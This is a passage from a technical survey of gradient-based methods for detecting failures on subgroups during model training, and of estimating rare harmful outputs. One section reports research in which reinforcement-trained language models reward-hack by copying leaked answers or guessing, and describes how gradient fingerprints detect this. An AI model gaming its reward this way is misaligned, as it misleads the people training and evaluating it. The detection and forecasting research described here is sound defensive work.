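Giving extra weight to the "rare" points improved the boundary in the first dataset. Accuracy averaged over the two classes rose, but total accuracy fell because more of the common points ended up on the wrong side. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method raised accuracy from 76.8% to 77.2%. The gain came mainly from images with mid-range cosines. Ordinary training did better on the quarter of images with the lowest cosines, although that quarter contained different images for each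 model. If a harmed group is in that quarter, the method could improve the average at the group's expense.

The cut-off of 0.07 doesn't carry over to other models. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, which is roughly 0.2 for a network with two dozen parameters and 0.001 for one with a million. In a large model, a cosine near zero may therefore mean only that an example's gradient is largely unrelated to the average gradient. For training, Chen and colleagues divide each cosine by a running average of its size, which partly corrects for this.

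The mean gradient is also a poor reference late in training. If the groups' gradients cancel, the mean is close to zero and its direction is mostly noise. Comparing the groups' gradients with one another avoids that problem.

### Conflict within a mini-batch

Bui, Yao and Wang (2026), in *GRAIN*, looked for conflict while fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on a small task called RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They compared two runs that differed only in their random seed. One reached an accuracy of 84.5%, while the other failed at 52.7%, barely better than guessing. At every step, the researchers split the mini-batch at random into two groups and recorded a "cancellation event" if

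- the cosine between the two group gradients was negative, and
- the mean of their lengths was below about 23.9, the 25th percentile in the successful run.

These events occurred in 43.2% of the failed run's steps and 12.4% of the successful run's. The rate rose above 50% late in the failed run but declined after about step 70 in the successful run.

Bui and colleagues argue that opposing gradients stall training. The figures are consistent with that, but they would look much the same if the failed run had stalled for another reason. The length threshold comes from the successful run, so at most a quarter of that run's steps could count, while the failed run had no such limit. If half of that quarter had a negative cosine, the rate would be 12.5%, almost exactly what the researchers found.

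The groups are also random halves, so they don't represent different kinds of input, and both have the same expected gradient. When that gradient is tiny compared with the noise, the two measured gradients oppose each other about half the time. A model stuck on a plateau would therefore produce many short, opposing gradients, whatever caused it to get stuck. In true cancellation, however, the group gradients are long and only their average is short.

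The remedy in *GRAIN* is more relevant to protecting groups. It replaces the average gradient with the shortest weighted mean of the group gradients:

update direction = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …, with weights that are at least 0, add up to 1, and make the result as short as possible.

The inner product of this direction with each group gradient is never negative, so a small enough step raises no group's loss. In the earlier example of a 1% group, where the gradients had equal length and a cosine of −0.3, an ordinary step raised the group's loss by 0.0029. The shortest weighted mean gives the two gradients equal weight, and a step of the same size then lowers both losses by 0.0035. The majority's loss falls by about two thirds less than it did with the ordinary step.

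This guarantee holds only for the groups the developer supplies. Bui and colleagues mostly used two to four arbitrary groups per mini-batch, and a few examples from a rare subgroup would have little effect on the mean gradient of the group they were assigned to. Over ten seeds on RTE, the method raised mean accuracy from 76.2% to 82.6% and cut the standard deviation from 15.4 points to 1.2. These results are good evidence that the method makes training steadier, but they don't show whether any particular subgroup benefited.

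### Real groups against random groups

*PRIME*, the click-prediction study, matched its random groups to the real ones by size and by the share of clicks. Both controls matter.

Size matters because small groups can look distinctive by chance, as the previous section explained. If V is the variance of the per-example gradients, two random groups of n examples have an expected cosine of roughly

1 / (1 + V / (n|g|²)).

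Suppose V is 1,000 times |g|². The mean gradients of two groups of 100 examples then have a cosine of about 0.09, while those of two groups of 4,096 have a cosine of about 0.80, even though all the examples come from the same source. Comparing small real groups with large random ones would therefore show apparent conflict in any dataset.

A group's share of clicks affects the direction of its average gradient because each example's gradient contains the model's error, p − y. This error is negative for a click and positive for a non-click, so clicks and non-clicks push the model's score in opposite directions. A group with many clicks can therefore have a gradient that opposes the gradient of a group with few clicks, even if the same features predict clicks in both.

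The researchers made 48 comparisons, covering four model designs, three saved copies of each, and four ways of grouping the data (site category, app category, device type and hour). Every group supplied 4,096 examples, half of them clicks, and the researchers reshuffled the random groups 2,000 times. The real groups' cosines were on average 0.30 lower than the random groups'. *Coherent Gradients* (2020) had used a similar control to compare clean and corrupted examples, with a "null world" in which the two did not differ.

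The gap in *PRIME* is convincing evidence that the groups differ in more than size and click rate, but their gradients may not conflict. If the cosine falls from 0.9 to 0.6, all the inner products are still positive and a small step still helps every group. Clicks are much rarer in real traffic than in these samples, so the cosines during training may have been different.

The gap also depends on the model. It shrank from 0.302 to 0.198 when the researchers added small sub-networks and weighted each one according to the input. Adding about the same number of parameters but applying them equally to every input reduced the gap to 0.225, so about three quarters of the reduction came from extra capacity alone. A large gap may partly mean that the model is too small to serve all its groups well.

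### Clustering examples by their gradients

Without group labels, a developer can look for groups by clustering the gradients themselves. This resembles slice discovery, except that each example's position depends on the parameter change it needs and not only on what it looks like. The usual steps are:

1. Take a saved copy of the model and compute the gradient of each example, often for only a few layers.
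2. Multiply each gradient by a fixed random matrix to shorten it from millions of numbers to about a thousand. This approximately preserves the angles between gradients. With 1,024 numbers, the typical error in a cosine is about 0.03.
3. Scale every result to length 1, so that only direction counts.
4. Run a standard clustering algorithm.
5. Read some members of each cluster to find out what they have in common.

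*Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) clusters randomly projected gradients to find unlabelled modes in a language model's training data, such as different methods of solving the same problem.

### Inferring groups and outliers together

Methods that give extra weight to high-loss examples also give it to mislabelled ones, while methods that discard high-loss examples may discard a minority group. Jung (2022), in *Gradient Subgroup Scanning for Distributionally and Outlier Robust Models*, tried to separate the two on the assumption that gradients are similar within a group and more random among outliers. Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, developed this into a method called GRASP:

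1. Train an ordinary classifier and compute the gradient of each training example.
2. Within each class, subtract the mean gradient and compute the cosine between every pair of results.
3. Run DBSCAN, an algorithm that forms clusters where points are dense and marks isolated points as outliers.
4. Discard the outliers and train a new model with group DRO on the clusters.

The formula for logistic regression, a simple classifier with two classes, shows why this can work. If p is the predicted probability of class 1, the gradient is

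(p − y) · (x, 1),

that is, the input x, with a 1 appended, multiplied by the model's error. When the model is confidently right about an example, saturation brings its gradient close to zero. Subtracting the class mean μ then puts the example close to −μ, whatever its features. All the well-learned examples therefore form one tight cluster, even if they look very different, and the misclassified ones stay spread out according to their features. Although the method compares directions, the subtraction in the second step lets gradient length affect the result.

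Zeng and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the clusters matched the true groups. The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. "Features only" is the same procedure without gradients.

| Dataset | GEORGE | Features only | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Bird photographs | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
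| Online comments | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

GRASP identified the groups best on all four datasets, though it still matched them poorly on the comments. For the bird photographs, the classifier was a logistic regression on features from a fixed network, so each image's gradient was its features multiplied by its prediction error. The whole improvement over clustering the features therefore came from that multiplication.

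The next table gives worst-group accuracy after retraining.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | GEORGE | GRASP | Group DRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 66.7% | 53.3% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Bird photographs | 60.8% | 75.2% | 68.5% | 86.7% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 47.1% | 44.2% | 47.4% | 46.3% |
| Online comments | 46.6% | 59.0% | 68.0% | 69.4% |

Better clusters didn't always produce a better model. On the bird photographs, GRASP matched the true groups far more closely than GEORGE did, but its worst-group accuracy was 6.7 points lower. On COMPAS, even using the true groups gave no improvement over ordinary training.

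The best evidence that GRASP withstands outliers comes from the artificial data. When the researchers flipped 5% of the labels, GRASP's match with the true groups stayed at 0.69, while GEORGE's fell from 0.60 to 0.46. They also corrupted the bird photographs, but each method's reported accuracies there are identical to its accuracies on the online comments, which looks like a copying error. The figures for the corrupted birds are probably the wrong ones, because the average accuracies, 90% and 91%, are closer to the other methods' results on the comments than to their results on the birds.

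Zeng and colleagues point out that GRASP can't find subgroups among the examples that the model classifies correctly. Very small groups may be a worse problem, because DBSCAN needs a minimum density of points to form a cluster and could mark a group with only a few members as outliers. GRASP would then delete the group from the training data, which is probably worse for its members than ordinary training.

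### Gradient fingerprints of reward hacking

A newer application concerns reward hacking, where a model earns its reward by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. Language models often learn to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a response that copies a leaked answer earns as much as one that solves the problem. Either way, the average reward rises and the written reasoning may look plausible.

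Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, tested whether gradients can tell such responses apart. In their mathematics task, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. The coding task had a similar leak. In the logic task, the loophole was that a model could guess among a few options. Their method works as follows:

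1. Choose the five layers that change the model's internal representation most, which are those whose output is least similar to the output of the layer before.
2. Attach adapters to these layers. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters, here of a kind called LoRA, and the rest of the model stays frozen.
3. For each response, compute the gradient of its language-modelling loss with respect to the adapters only.
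4. Project the gradient at random to 1,024 numbers and scale it to length 1. The result is the fingerprint.
5. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters with K-means.
6. Inspect the 16 responses closest to the centre of each cluster, and label the cluster with more genuine solutions as "non-hacking".
7. Score every response by its relative distance from the two centres.

Choosing layers made the calculation 3.6 times as fast as putting adapters in every layer, and about 43 times as fast as using the full gradient. It also improved detection. On the logic task at step 5, the F1 score rose from 73% to 83%. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged responses that are correctly flagged, with recall, the share of the target responses that the method finds.)

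Wang and colleagues compared the fingerprints with two methods that don't use gradients. CoT-Monitor uses another language model to read the reasoning and judge it. TRACE cuts the reasoning short at various points and checks whether the model can already give the rewarded answer.

| Task | Gradient fingerprints | TRACE | CoT-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | about 80% | about 60% | about 40% |
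| Code | about 80% | about 60% | about 10% |
| Mathematics, before hacking dominated | 67% to 77% | at most 53% | at most 43% |

The comparison somewhat favours the fingerprints because GPT-5.3 was the expert inspecting the 32 responses, while the monitor that read every response was a weaker model with 72 billion parameters (32 billion for code). A stronger monitor might close some of the gap, but it would cost much more to run. GPT-5.3 was also fairly easy to fool. On the coding task, it accepted 94% to 100% of the responses it inspected in the better cluster, but only 55% to 59% of that cluster was genuine, which the researchers found by replacing the leaked hints with wrong ones. The method still worked because the inspector only has to decide which cluster is better.

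Gradient direction clearly carried information here that length did not. On the mathematics task at step 5, the mean gradient norm was 0.23 for hacks and 0.24 for genuine solutions, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 in each group, so ranking examples by norm would not have separated the two. Clustering the model's internal representations from the same layers did help, but its F1 was only 0.65, compared with 0.77 for the fingerprints.

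The fingerprints also helped repair the model. On the mathematics task, the model genuinely solved only 5.7% of the test problems after training with the leaked answers, compared with 48.4% after training without leaks. The researchers went back to a saved copy that solved 30.5% and fine-tuned it on its own correct answers. Accuracy rose to 37.1% when they selected the answers by fingerprint, 35.0% when they used TRACE and 32.0% when they selected at random.

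### When one kind of response is rare

The mathematics task also exposed a weakness in the method. The F1 score was 0.77, 0.76 and 0.67 at steps 5, 10 and 15, but fell to 0.16 at step 20, when 92% of the responses were hacks. Wang and colleagues explain that K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it stopped separating hacks from genuine solutions. If the score measures how well the method finds the genuine 8%, a random half-and-half split would score about 0.14, so the method did little better than chance.

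Wang and colleagues regard this as a minor problem because developers would want to catch hacking before it becomes dominant. But K-means doesn't identify which cluster contains the hacks, so it should also work poorly when hacks are rare. This is an inference, since they did not test very rare hacks.

A rough calculation supports it. K-means places its centres to minimise the mean squared distance from each point to the nearest centre. If a failure makes up a share p of the examples and lies at distance D from the others, giving it its own cluster lowers that mean by p(1 − p)D². The alternative is to cut the ordinary examples in half. If they follow a bell curve with standard deviation s along some direction, this lowers the mean by about 0.64s². The rare failure therefore gets its own cluster only if roughly

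D / s > √(0.64 / (p(1 − p))).

| Share of examples with the failure | Distance needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 8% | 2.9 |
| 1% | 8.0 |
| 0.1% | 25.3 |

Every fingerprint has length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. A failure in 0.1% of responses would get its own cluster only if the ordinary responses had a standard deviation below about 0.08 in every direction. Inspecting responses from each cluster probably wouldn't help either. If hacks made up 1% of responses and were spread evenly over both clusters, 32 inspected responses would include at least one hack only about a quarter of the time.

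In the one comparison available, on the mathematics task at step 10, adding clusters lowered the K-means score from 0.75 with two clusters to 0.72 with three and 0.63 with four. HDBSCAN, which is related to the algorithm in GRASP and doesn't favour clusters of equal size, scored only 0.57. On the logic task, a third cluster had appeared by step 25, and forcing the responses into two clusters lowered the score.

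A developer who already has some confirmed cases of a failure can avoid clustering. *Grad Detect* computes reference gradients for known categories of answer and measures the cosine similarity between them and each new example's gradient, layer by layer. A developer could use similar references to rank examples by their similarity to a failure, however rare, but the first cases have to be found by other means.

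## Failures that leave no mark on per-example gradients

A developer who measured every training example's gradient exactly would still miss some failures. The gradient may be the same whether or not the model is failing, too small to stand out, or missing from the batches the developer examines. This can happen when the training target is wrong, the model has already fitted the example, the example is rare, a reinforcement-learning method compares equal rewards, or training never included the input.

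### Wrong training targets

Suppose a model looks at a photograph of a skin lesion and gives "benign" a probability of 0.9, and the training label is also "benign". The model's error on that class is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The error is −0.1 if the lesion really is benign, and it is still −0.1 if the lesion is malignant and a doctor mislabelled it. Nothing else in the gradient depends on the true diagnosis either. The general argument runs as follows:

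1. A per-example gradient depends only on the parameters, the input and the training target.
2. Gradient statistics, such as norms, cosines, variances and clusters, depend only on the per-example gradients.
3. Two situations can have the same parameters, inputs and training targets but differ in what is truly correct.
4. Therefore every gradient statistic has the same value in both situations, and no test that uses only these statistics can tell them apart.

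Recording gradients throughout training doesn't help. Training uses only the starting parameters, the inputs, the targets and some random choices, so two runs that share all of these are identical at every step, even if the same label is wrong in one and right in the other. A test based on the gradients therefore gives the same result in both runs. Across such pairs, a test that detects 80% of the wrong labels also raises a false alarm on 80% of the right ones.

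Likewise, when a chatbot learns from user ratings, a rating of 9 for a given answer has the same effect on the gradient whether the answer helped or harmed the user. The reward gradient therefore couldn't have revealed the harm to the exploitable 2% of users in the simulated chatbot experiment.

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, calls a failure "structural" if no function of the available signals can distinguish it from normal operation, and "incidental" if a suitable measurement exists but nobody has installed it. One of Bajaj's structural cases is a bug in TRL, a widely used library for training language models by reinforcement learning. A single line of code replaced a per-token ratio with its average over the whole sequence. The gradients were wrong throughout the affected runs, but the loss fell as usual. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with a published specification.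 The targets were correct in this case, but the specification, like a biopsy of the lesion, provided information from outside the training run.

### What outside information adds

One objection is that the argument compares cases with identical inputs, but in real data the right and wrong targets mostly belong to different inputs. For example, a response that copies a leaked answer contains different words from one that solves the problem. If the model's computation also differs when it fails, the gradients may differ too. Gradient fingerprints used such differences to separate reward hacks from genuine solutions, even though both earned the same reward.

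Per-example gradients can correlate with subgroup failures, but the correlation is useful only to someone who knows its direction. If a developer finds two clusters of gradients, the gradients would look the same whichever cluster contained the failures, so someone has to check some examples against the ground truth.

A few checks may be enough to tell which cluster has the higher failure rate. If 80% of one cluster and 20% of the other are failures, checking one example from each gives the right answer 64% of the time, a tie 32% of the time and the wrong answer 4% of the time. Checking 16 from each would almost never give the wrong answer. But the checks need a source other than the training target, such as a biopsy, a hidden set of tests for a program, or an expert. The developer also has to repeat them when the model or the data changes, because the correlation between cluster and failure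 may change too.

Some methods look for wrong labels without any checks, but they assume that most labels are right, which is also outside information. Suppose doctors mislabelled 70% of a recognisable kind of lesion, and nothing in the photographs shows which ones. A well-calibrated model would give the wrong label a probability of 0.7. Its error would be 0.7 on the correctly labelled lesions and 0.3 on the mislabelled ones, so ranking by gradient length would flag the correct labels as the most suspect.

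### Saturation

Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the target class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives to the target. Its size falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.001 at p = 0.999, whether the label is right or wrong. The loss at p = 0.999 is also about 0.001, so a wrong label that the model has memorised won't appear near the top of a ranking by gradient size or loss.

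The signal may have been present earlier in training. If a two-class classifier starts at p = 0.5 on an example, and each training visit raises the target's score, relative to the other class, by the size of the current error, then the error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of visits.

| Visits to the example | Size of the output gradient |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
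| 1,000 | 0.001 |

Randomly mislabelled examples usually keep large gradients for longer than correctly labelled ones, as they did in the edge-of-stability experiments. A developer who saved copies of the model from that period can still check them for these large gradients. But if the wrong labels follow an easily learned pattern, such as one hospital always entering the wrong code, the model may fit them as quickly as the correct labels, so their gradients would not stay large for longer.

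Saturation also hides failures on new inputs. In the 2019 group DRO experiments, the standard models fitted the worst group's training examples so well that most of their gradients were probably close to zero, even though the models failed on new examples from that group. Gradients on held-out labelled examples would avoid this problem, but anyone who has those labels can measure the error directly.

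Methods that use only a gradient's direction are less affected by small gradients, because they scale every gradient to length 1, and the direction of a gradient of length 0.001 can still be informative. They still fail if rounding reduces the gradient to zero. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in training, has no values between about 0.996 and 1. Software that stored a probability of 0.999 in this format would round it to 1, making the gradient exactly zero. This is one reason to compute the loss in a more precise format.

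### Rare examples

If one kind of example makes up 1 in 10,000 of the data, the probability that a random batch of 1,024 contains none is

(1 − 0.0001)^1,024 ≈ 0.90.

About 90% of batches therefore contain no gradient from these examples. A developer who saves the per-example gradients at every hundredth step would record one about every 1,000 steps, on average. The model changes between these recordings, so they are hard to compare.

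The gaps between updates can be wide for rare words. A language model's first layer looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. If the model has a separate table for its output, a token's input embedding gets a gradient only from batches that contain the token. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) calculates the number of these updates for a training run of 200 billion tokens, with 16,384 tokens per batch. The rarest tokens it considers would get about 1,660 updates. Over the run's roughly 12.2 million steps, that is about one update every 7,350 steps.

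Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that common tokens get six orders of magnitude more gradient signal than rare ones, which looks too high. They list 1.66 billion updates for a common token, but a token can get at most one update per step, so the figure must count occurrences. The ratio of updates is about 7,350 to 1. The token frequencies also come from a sample of Wikipedia text, so the numbers for the actual training data may be different.

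In a billion-parameter model from the same study, the embeddings of rare tokens were shorter than those of common tokens, and they kept shrinking during training while the others grew. This fits the idea that rare tokens get too little training, but weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, could have the same effect. The length of an embedding also doesn't measure how well the model handles the token.

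The proposed remedy gives each token several extra embeddings and feeds them into every layer. This lowered the loss at every level of token frequency. The extra embeddings strengthen the training signal when a rare token appears, but they don't make it appear more often, so anyone monitoring its gradient has to wait just as long for each occurrence.

### Large gradients that samples miss

A rare gradient can be large enough to matter for the average and still be missing from most samples. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, give a simple calculation. Suppose the gradient is G/p with probability p, and zero otherwise. Then

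mean = p × (G/p) = G,

variance = G²/p − G² = G²(1/p − 1).

As p gets smaller, the mean stays the same while the variance grows without limit.

With G = 1 and p = 1 in 10,000, the rare gradient is 10,000 and the variance is 9,999. In about 90% of samples of 1,024, every gradient is zero, so the sample mean and variance are both 0 and the estimate looks perfectly reliable. If the sample contains the rare gradient once, its mean is about 9.8 and its variance about 98,000, both roughly ten times too high. A sample of this size therefore never gives an estimate close to the truth. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 30,000 examples to have a 95% chance of catching the rare gradient at least once.

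This is a problem for any warning system that relies on measured variance, because the variance is lowest in the samples that missed the event. Onoda and colleagues studied robot control in simulators, where a gradient can jump when two objects touch. They found that careful weighting by measured variance worked well on standard robotics tasks without any attempt to detect such jumps. The problem is mathematically real, but their results suggest that it may not matter much in some applications.

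### Silent groups in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has its own way of producing a gradient of exactly zero. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for teaching language models to reason, the model answers the same prompt several times and an automatic checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The method then compares the answers with one another. The weight of answer i in the update, called its advantage, is

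advantage = (reward of answer i − mean reward) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. If every answer gets the same reward, no answer is better or worse than the mean, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. (Some versions add a penalty for drifting away from an earlier model, which still has a gradient.)

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such a set of answers a silent group. Here "group" means the answers to one prompt and not a subset of the data. If k of the G answers are correct, they show that the update from that prompt is exactly

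σ × (mean gradient of the correct answers − mean gradient of the wrong answers), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G,

where the gradients are those of each answer's log-probability. The factor σ is 0.5 when four of eight answers are correct, 0.33 when one is, and 0 when all or none are. If the model solves the prompt with probability p, the group is silent with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

If each answer has a 5% chance of success, the probability that all eight fail is 0.95⁸ ≈ 66%. A 95% chance of at least one success would require 59 answers.

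Bay and Yearick used Big-Math to estimate how common silent groups are. Big-Math contains 215,608 math problems and lists how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts.

| Answers per prompt | Share of prompts whose group is silent |
|---|---|
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 44% |
| 16 | 32% |
| 32 | 23% |
| 64 | 17% |

Drawing eight of the recorded attempts for each problem, without using the formula, gave 43%, so the formula describes these data well. The paper adds that 11.2% of the problems would be silent with any number of answers, because the model had solved them either every time (7.2%) or never (4.0%). That is probably too pessimistic. A problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 53% chance of producing no correct answer in 64 attempts, so the model would solve some of the 4.0% if it tried often enough.

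When all the answers to a prompt receive the same reward, the prompt contributes no gradient, which makes two kinds of worsening hard to detect from the gradients. First, suppose the model used to solve a prompt every time and now solves it 98% of the time. If it samples eight answers, all eight are still correct 85% of the time, so the prompt usually still contributes no gradient. Second, a prompt that the model never solves has no influence on the parameters, so nothing in the update counteracts a change that makes the prompt even harder.

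Bay and Yearick also ran a simulation with 6,000 prompts, in which the share of silent groups rose towards 100% as the model mastered the prompts. The simulation can't show harm of this kind, because each prompt had its own parameter, so learning one prompt couldn't affect another. They have not yet tested their predictions while training an actual language model.

A group also produces no policy gradient if all eight answers exploit a loophole in the checker, because they all receive the same reward, just as eight genuine solutions would. Gradient fingerprints avoid this problem because they use the gradient of the language-modelling loss on each response, which doesn't depend on the reward.

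The rewards show whether the answers in a silent group were all right or all wrong, so the simplest safeguard is to record the success rate on every prompt. This matters most with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards silent groups and draws more prompts to replace them. DAPO learned fastest in the simulation but used 3.5 times as many samples. A developer who records success rates only for the groups DAPO keeps would lose track of the prompts the model always fails.

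### Inputs absent from training

An input that never occurs in the training data has no training gradient. Developers can write such inputs and test them, but this finds only failures that somebody has thought of and that are common enough to appear in a test. Two newer approaches try to address failures that these tests miss. Low-probability estimation estimates the chance of a failure that is too rare to sample. Forecasting measures the most dangerous prompts in a limited test set and extrapolates to a larger number of prompts.

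Both approaches need a rule or a judge that recognises the failure, so they don't solve the problem of wrong targets. They also measure the model as it is now, so a developer would have to run them before and after a change to find out whether the risk has grown.

### Low-probability estimation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the problem formally. Given a model M, a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no property C of the output, estimate

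probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for a random input x,

when the probability is too small for ordinary sampling. They used language models with one, two and four layers, fed them random sequences of tokens, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. The true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The researchers knew them because they had run each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

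Researchers have tested two ways to estimate how likely a model is to produce a rare output. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that produces the output more often, then reweights the inputs to correct for this. It works only if some of the sampled inputs produce the output. Activation extrapolation doesn't need any such inputs. It records the model's internal states on ordinary inputs and uses them to estimate the probability of a state that would produce the rare output.

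The best version of activation extrapolation was QLD (quadratic logit decomposition). It splits each recorded state into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different inputs in every possible way. From 65,536 states it gets about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to estimate very small probabilities. Its weakness is that it treats the two parts as independent. For example, if a failure needs two features, each present in 1 in 10,000 inputs, its probability is 1 in 100 million when the features are independent but 1 in 10,000 when they always occur together.

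In 2024, importance sampling gave better estimates than QLD, and both did better than ordinary sampling. But importance sampling must fail in some cases, such as Wu and Hilton's example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but anyone can easily estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random.

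Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same models and data with a method that reaches the rare event in stages:

1. Fit a probability distribution to the model's internal states on ordinary inputs.
2. Draw many states from it and measure how far the target token is from being the top prediction in each.
3. Discard the states that are furthest away, copy the others, and move the copies around at random without letting them fall back.
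4. Repeat until the states produce the target token, and multiply together the shares that survived each round.

If a tenth of the states survive each of seven rounds, the estimate is 1 in 10 million.

The best method depended on how the researchers penalised errors. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the new method was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, QLD did better, because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Before scoring, the 2024 comparison adjusted such estimates with a correction fitted using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have for a real model. The later ranking is therefore probably the better guide for anyone who wants to use these methods.

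The estimates fall far short of a safety guarantee, and Parulekar and Liu describe them as diagnostic evidence, not certification. The experiments used tiny models, random tokens instead of real prompts, and single-token failures. Methods that work on internal states can also produce states that no actual text would.

It may be possible to do without samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, roughly how the network's internal values are distributed. This was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computing, and the advantage grew as the event became rarer. The result is encouraging mathematically, but the networks were simple and untrained, with random weights. Training creates structure that such approximations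 may not capture, so there is little evidence yet that the method would work on real language models.

### Rare answers to a known prompt

A failure can also be rare because the model chooses its words partly at random. The model may answer an ordinary prompt from the test set safely 9,999 times out of 10,000. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. They first took each model's most probable answer to each request, then sampled 10,000 answers to every request.

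| Model | Harmful in the most probable answer | Harmful at least once in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which answers were harmful, and with so many samples, even rare errors by the judge can inflate the figures. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests would seem to have at least one harmful answer even if the tested model never gave any. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made this error less often, at least on that model's answers.

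To avoid sampling so many answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They sampled from a copy of the model that they had made more likely to answer harmfully by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Suppose the copy answers harmfully half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. Each harmful answer then gets a weight of 1/5,000, so the estimated rate of harmful answers for the original is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

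The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But if the original model gives a kind of harmful answer that the copy almost never gives, most estimates will be too low, for the reason given in the calculation of rare large gradients. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a copy by sampling only from the original model and repeatedly shifting effort towards partly written answers that seem to be heading for the rare event. All this work is recent, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

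### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

A probability for one prompt doesn't answer the question most developers have before a release, which is what will happen over millions of prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. Small probabilities add up. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. In practice much of the risk comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, so the method concentrates on those:

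1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

For example, suppose that 1% of the test prompts have an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and 0.1% have one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, as the prompts become ten times as rare, and the straight line means that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity. The most dangerous of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would probably have found nothing.

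Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using then-current Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Having fewer underestimates is useful because they are the more dangerous error, but a factor of ten either way is still a wide margin for a release decision.

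Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which can be calculated without sampling. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. Angell and colleagues have since estimated the probability of any harmful answer instead of a particular sentence or keyword, and report that these estimates also give accurate forecasts for prompts outside the test set.

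The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, which would be false if users changed their behaviour or attackers adapted to the model. The forecasts also covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the tests, while a popular chatbot answers billions.

The straight line may also not continue beyond the tested prompts. Suppose that 1 in 10 million prompts contains a phrase that always triggers the failure, and all others are harmless. A test with 1,000 prompts has a 0.01% chance of including the phrase. If the test misses it, the ten highest scores come from harmless prompts, and extrapolating from them would not reveal the trigger. An estimate based on the model's internal states might in principle detect it, but nobody has yet shown this for a language model of realistic size.

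## Gradient signals that appear but mislead

A gradient statistic can change for reasons unrelated to harm to a group. A large gradient may come from a mislabeled example, and conflict between two groups' gradients may be only weakly related to either group's final performance. Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when real failures are rare.

### Rare examples and wrong labels

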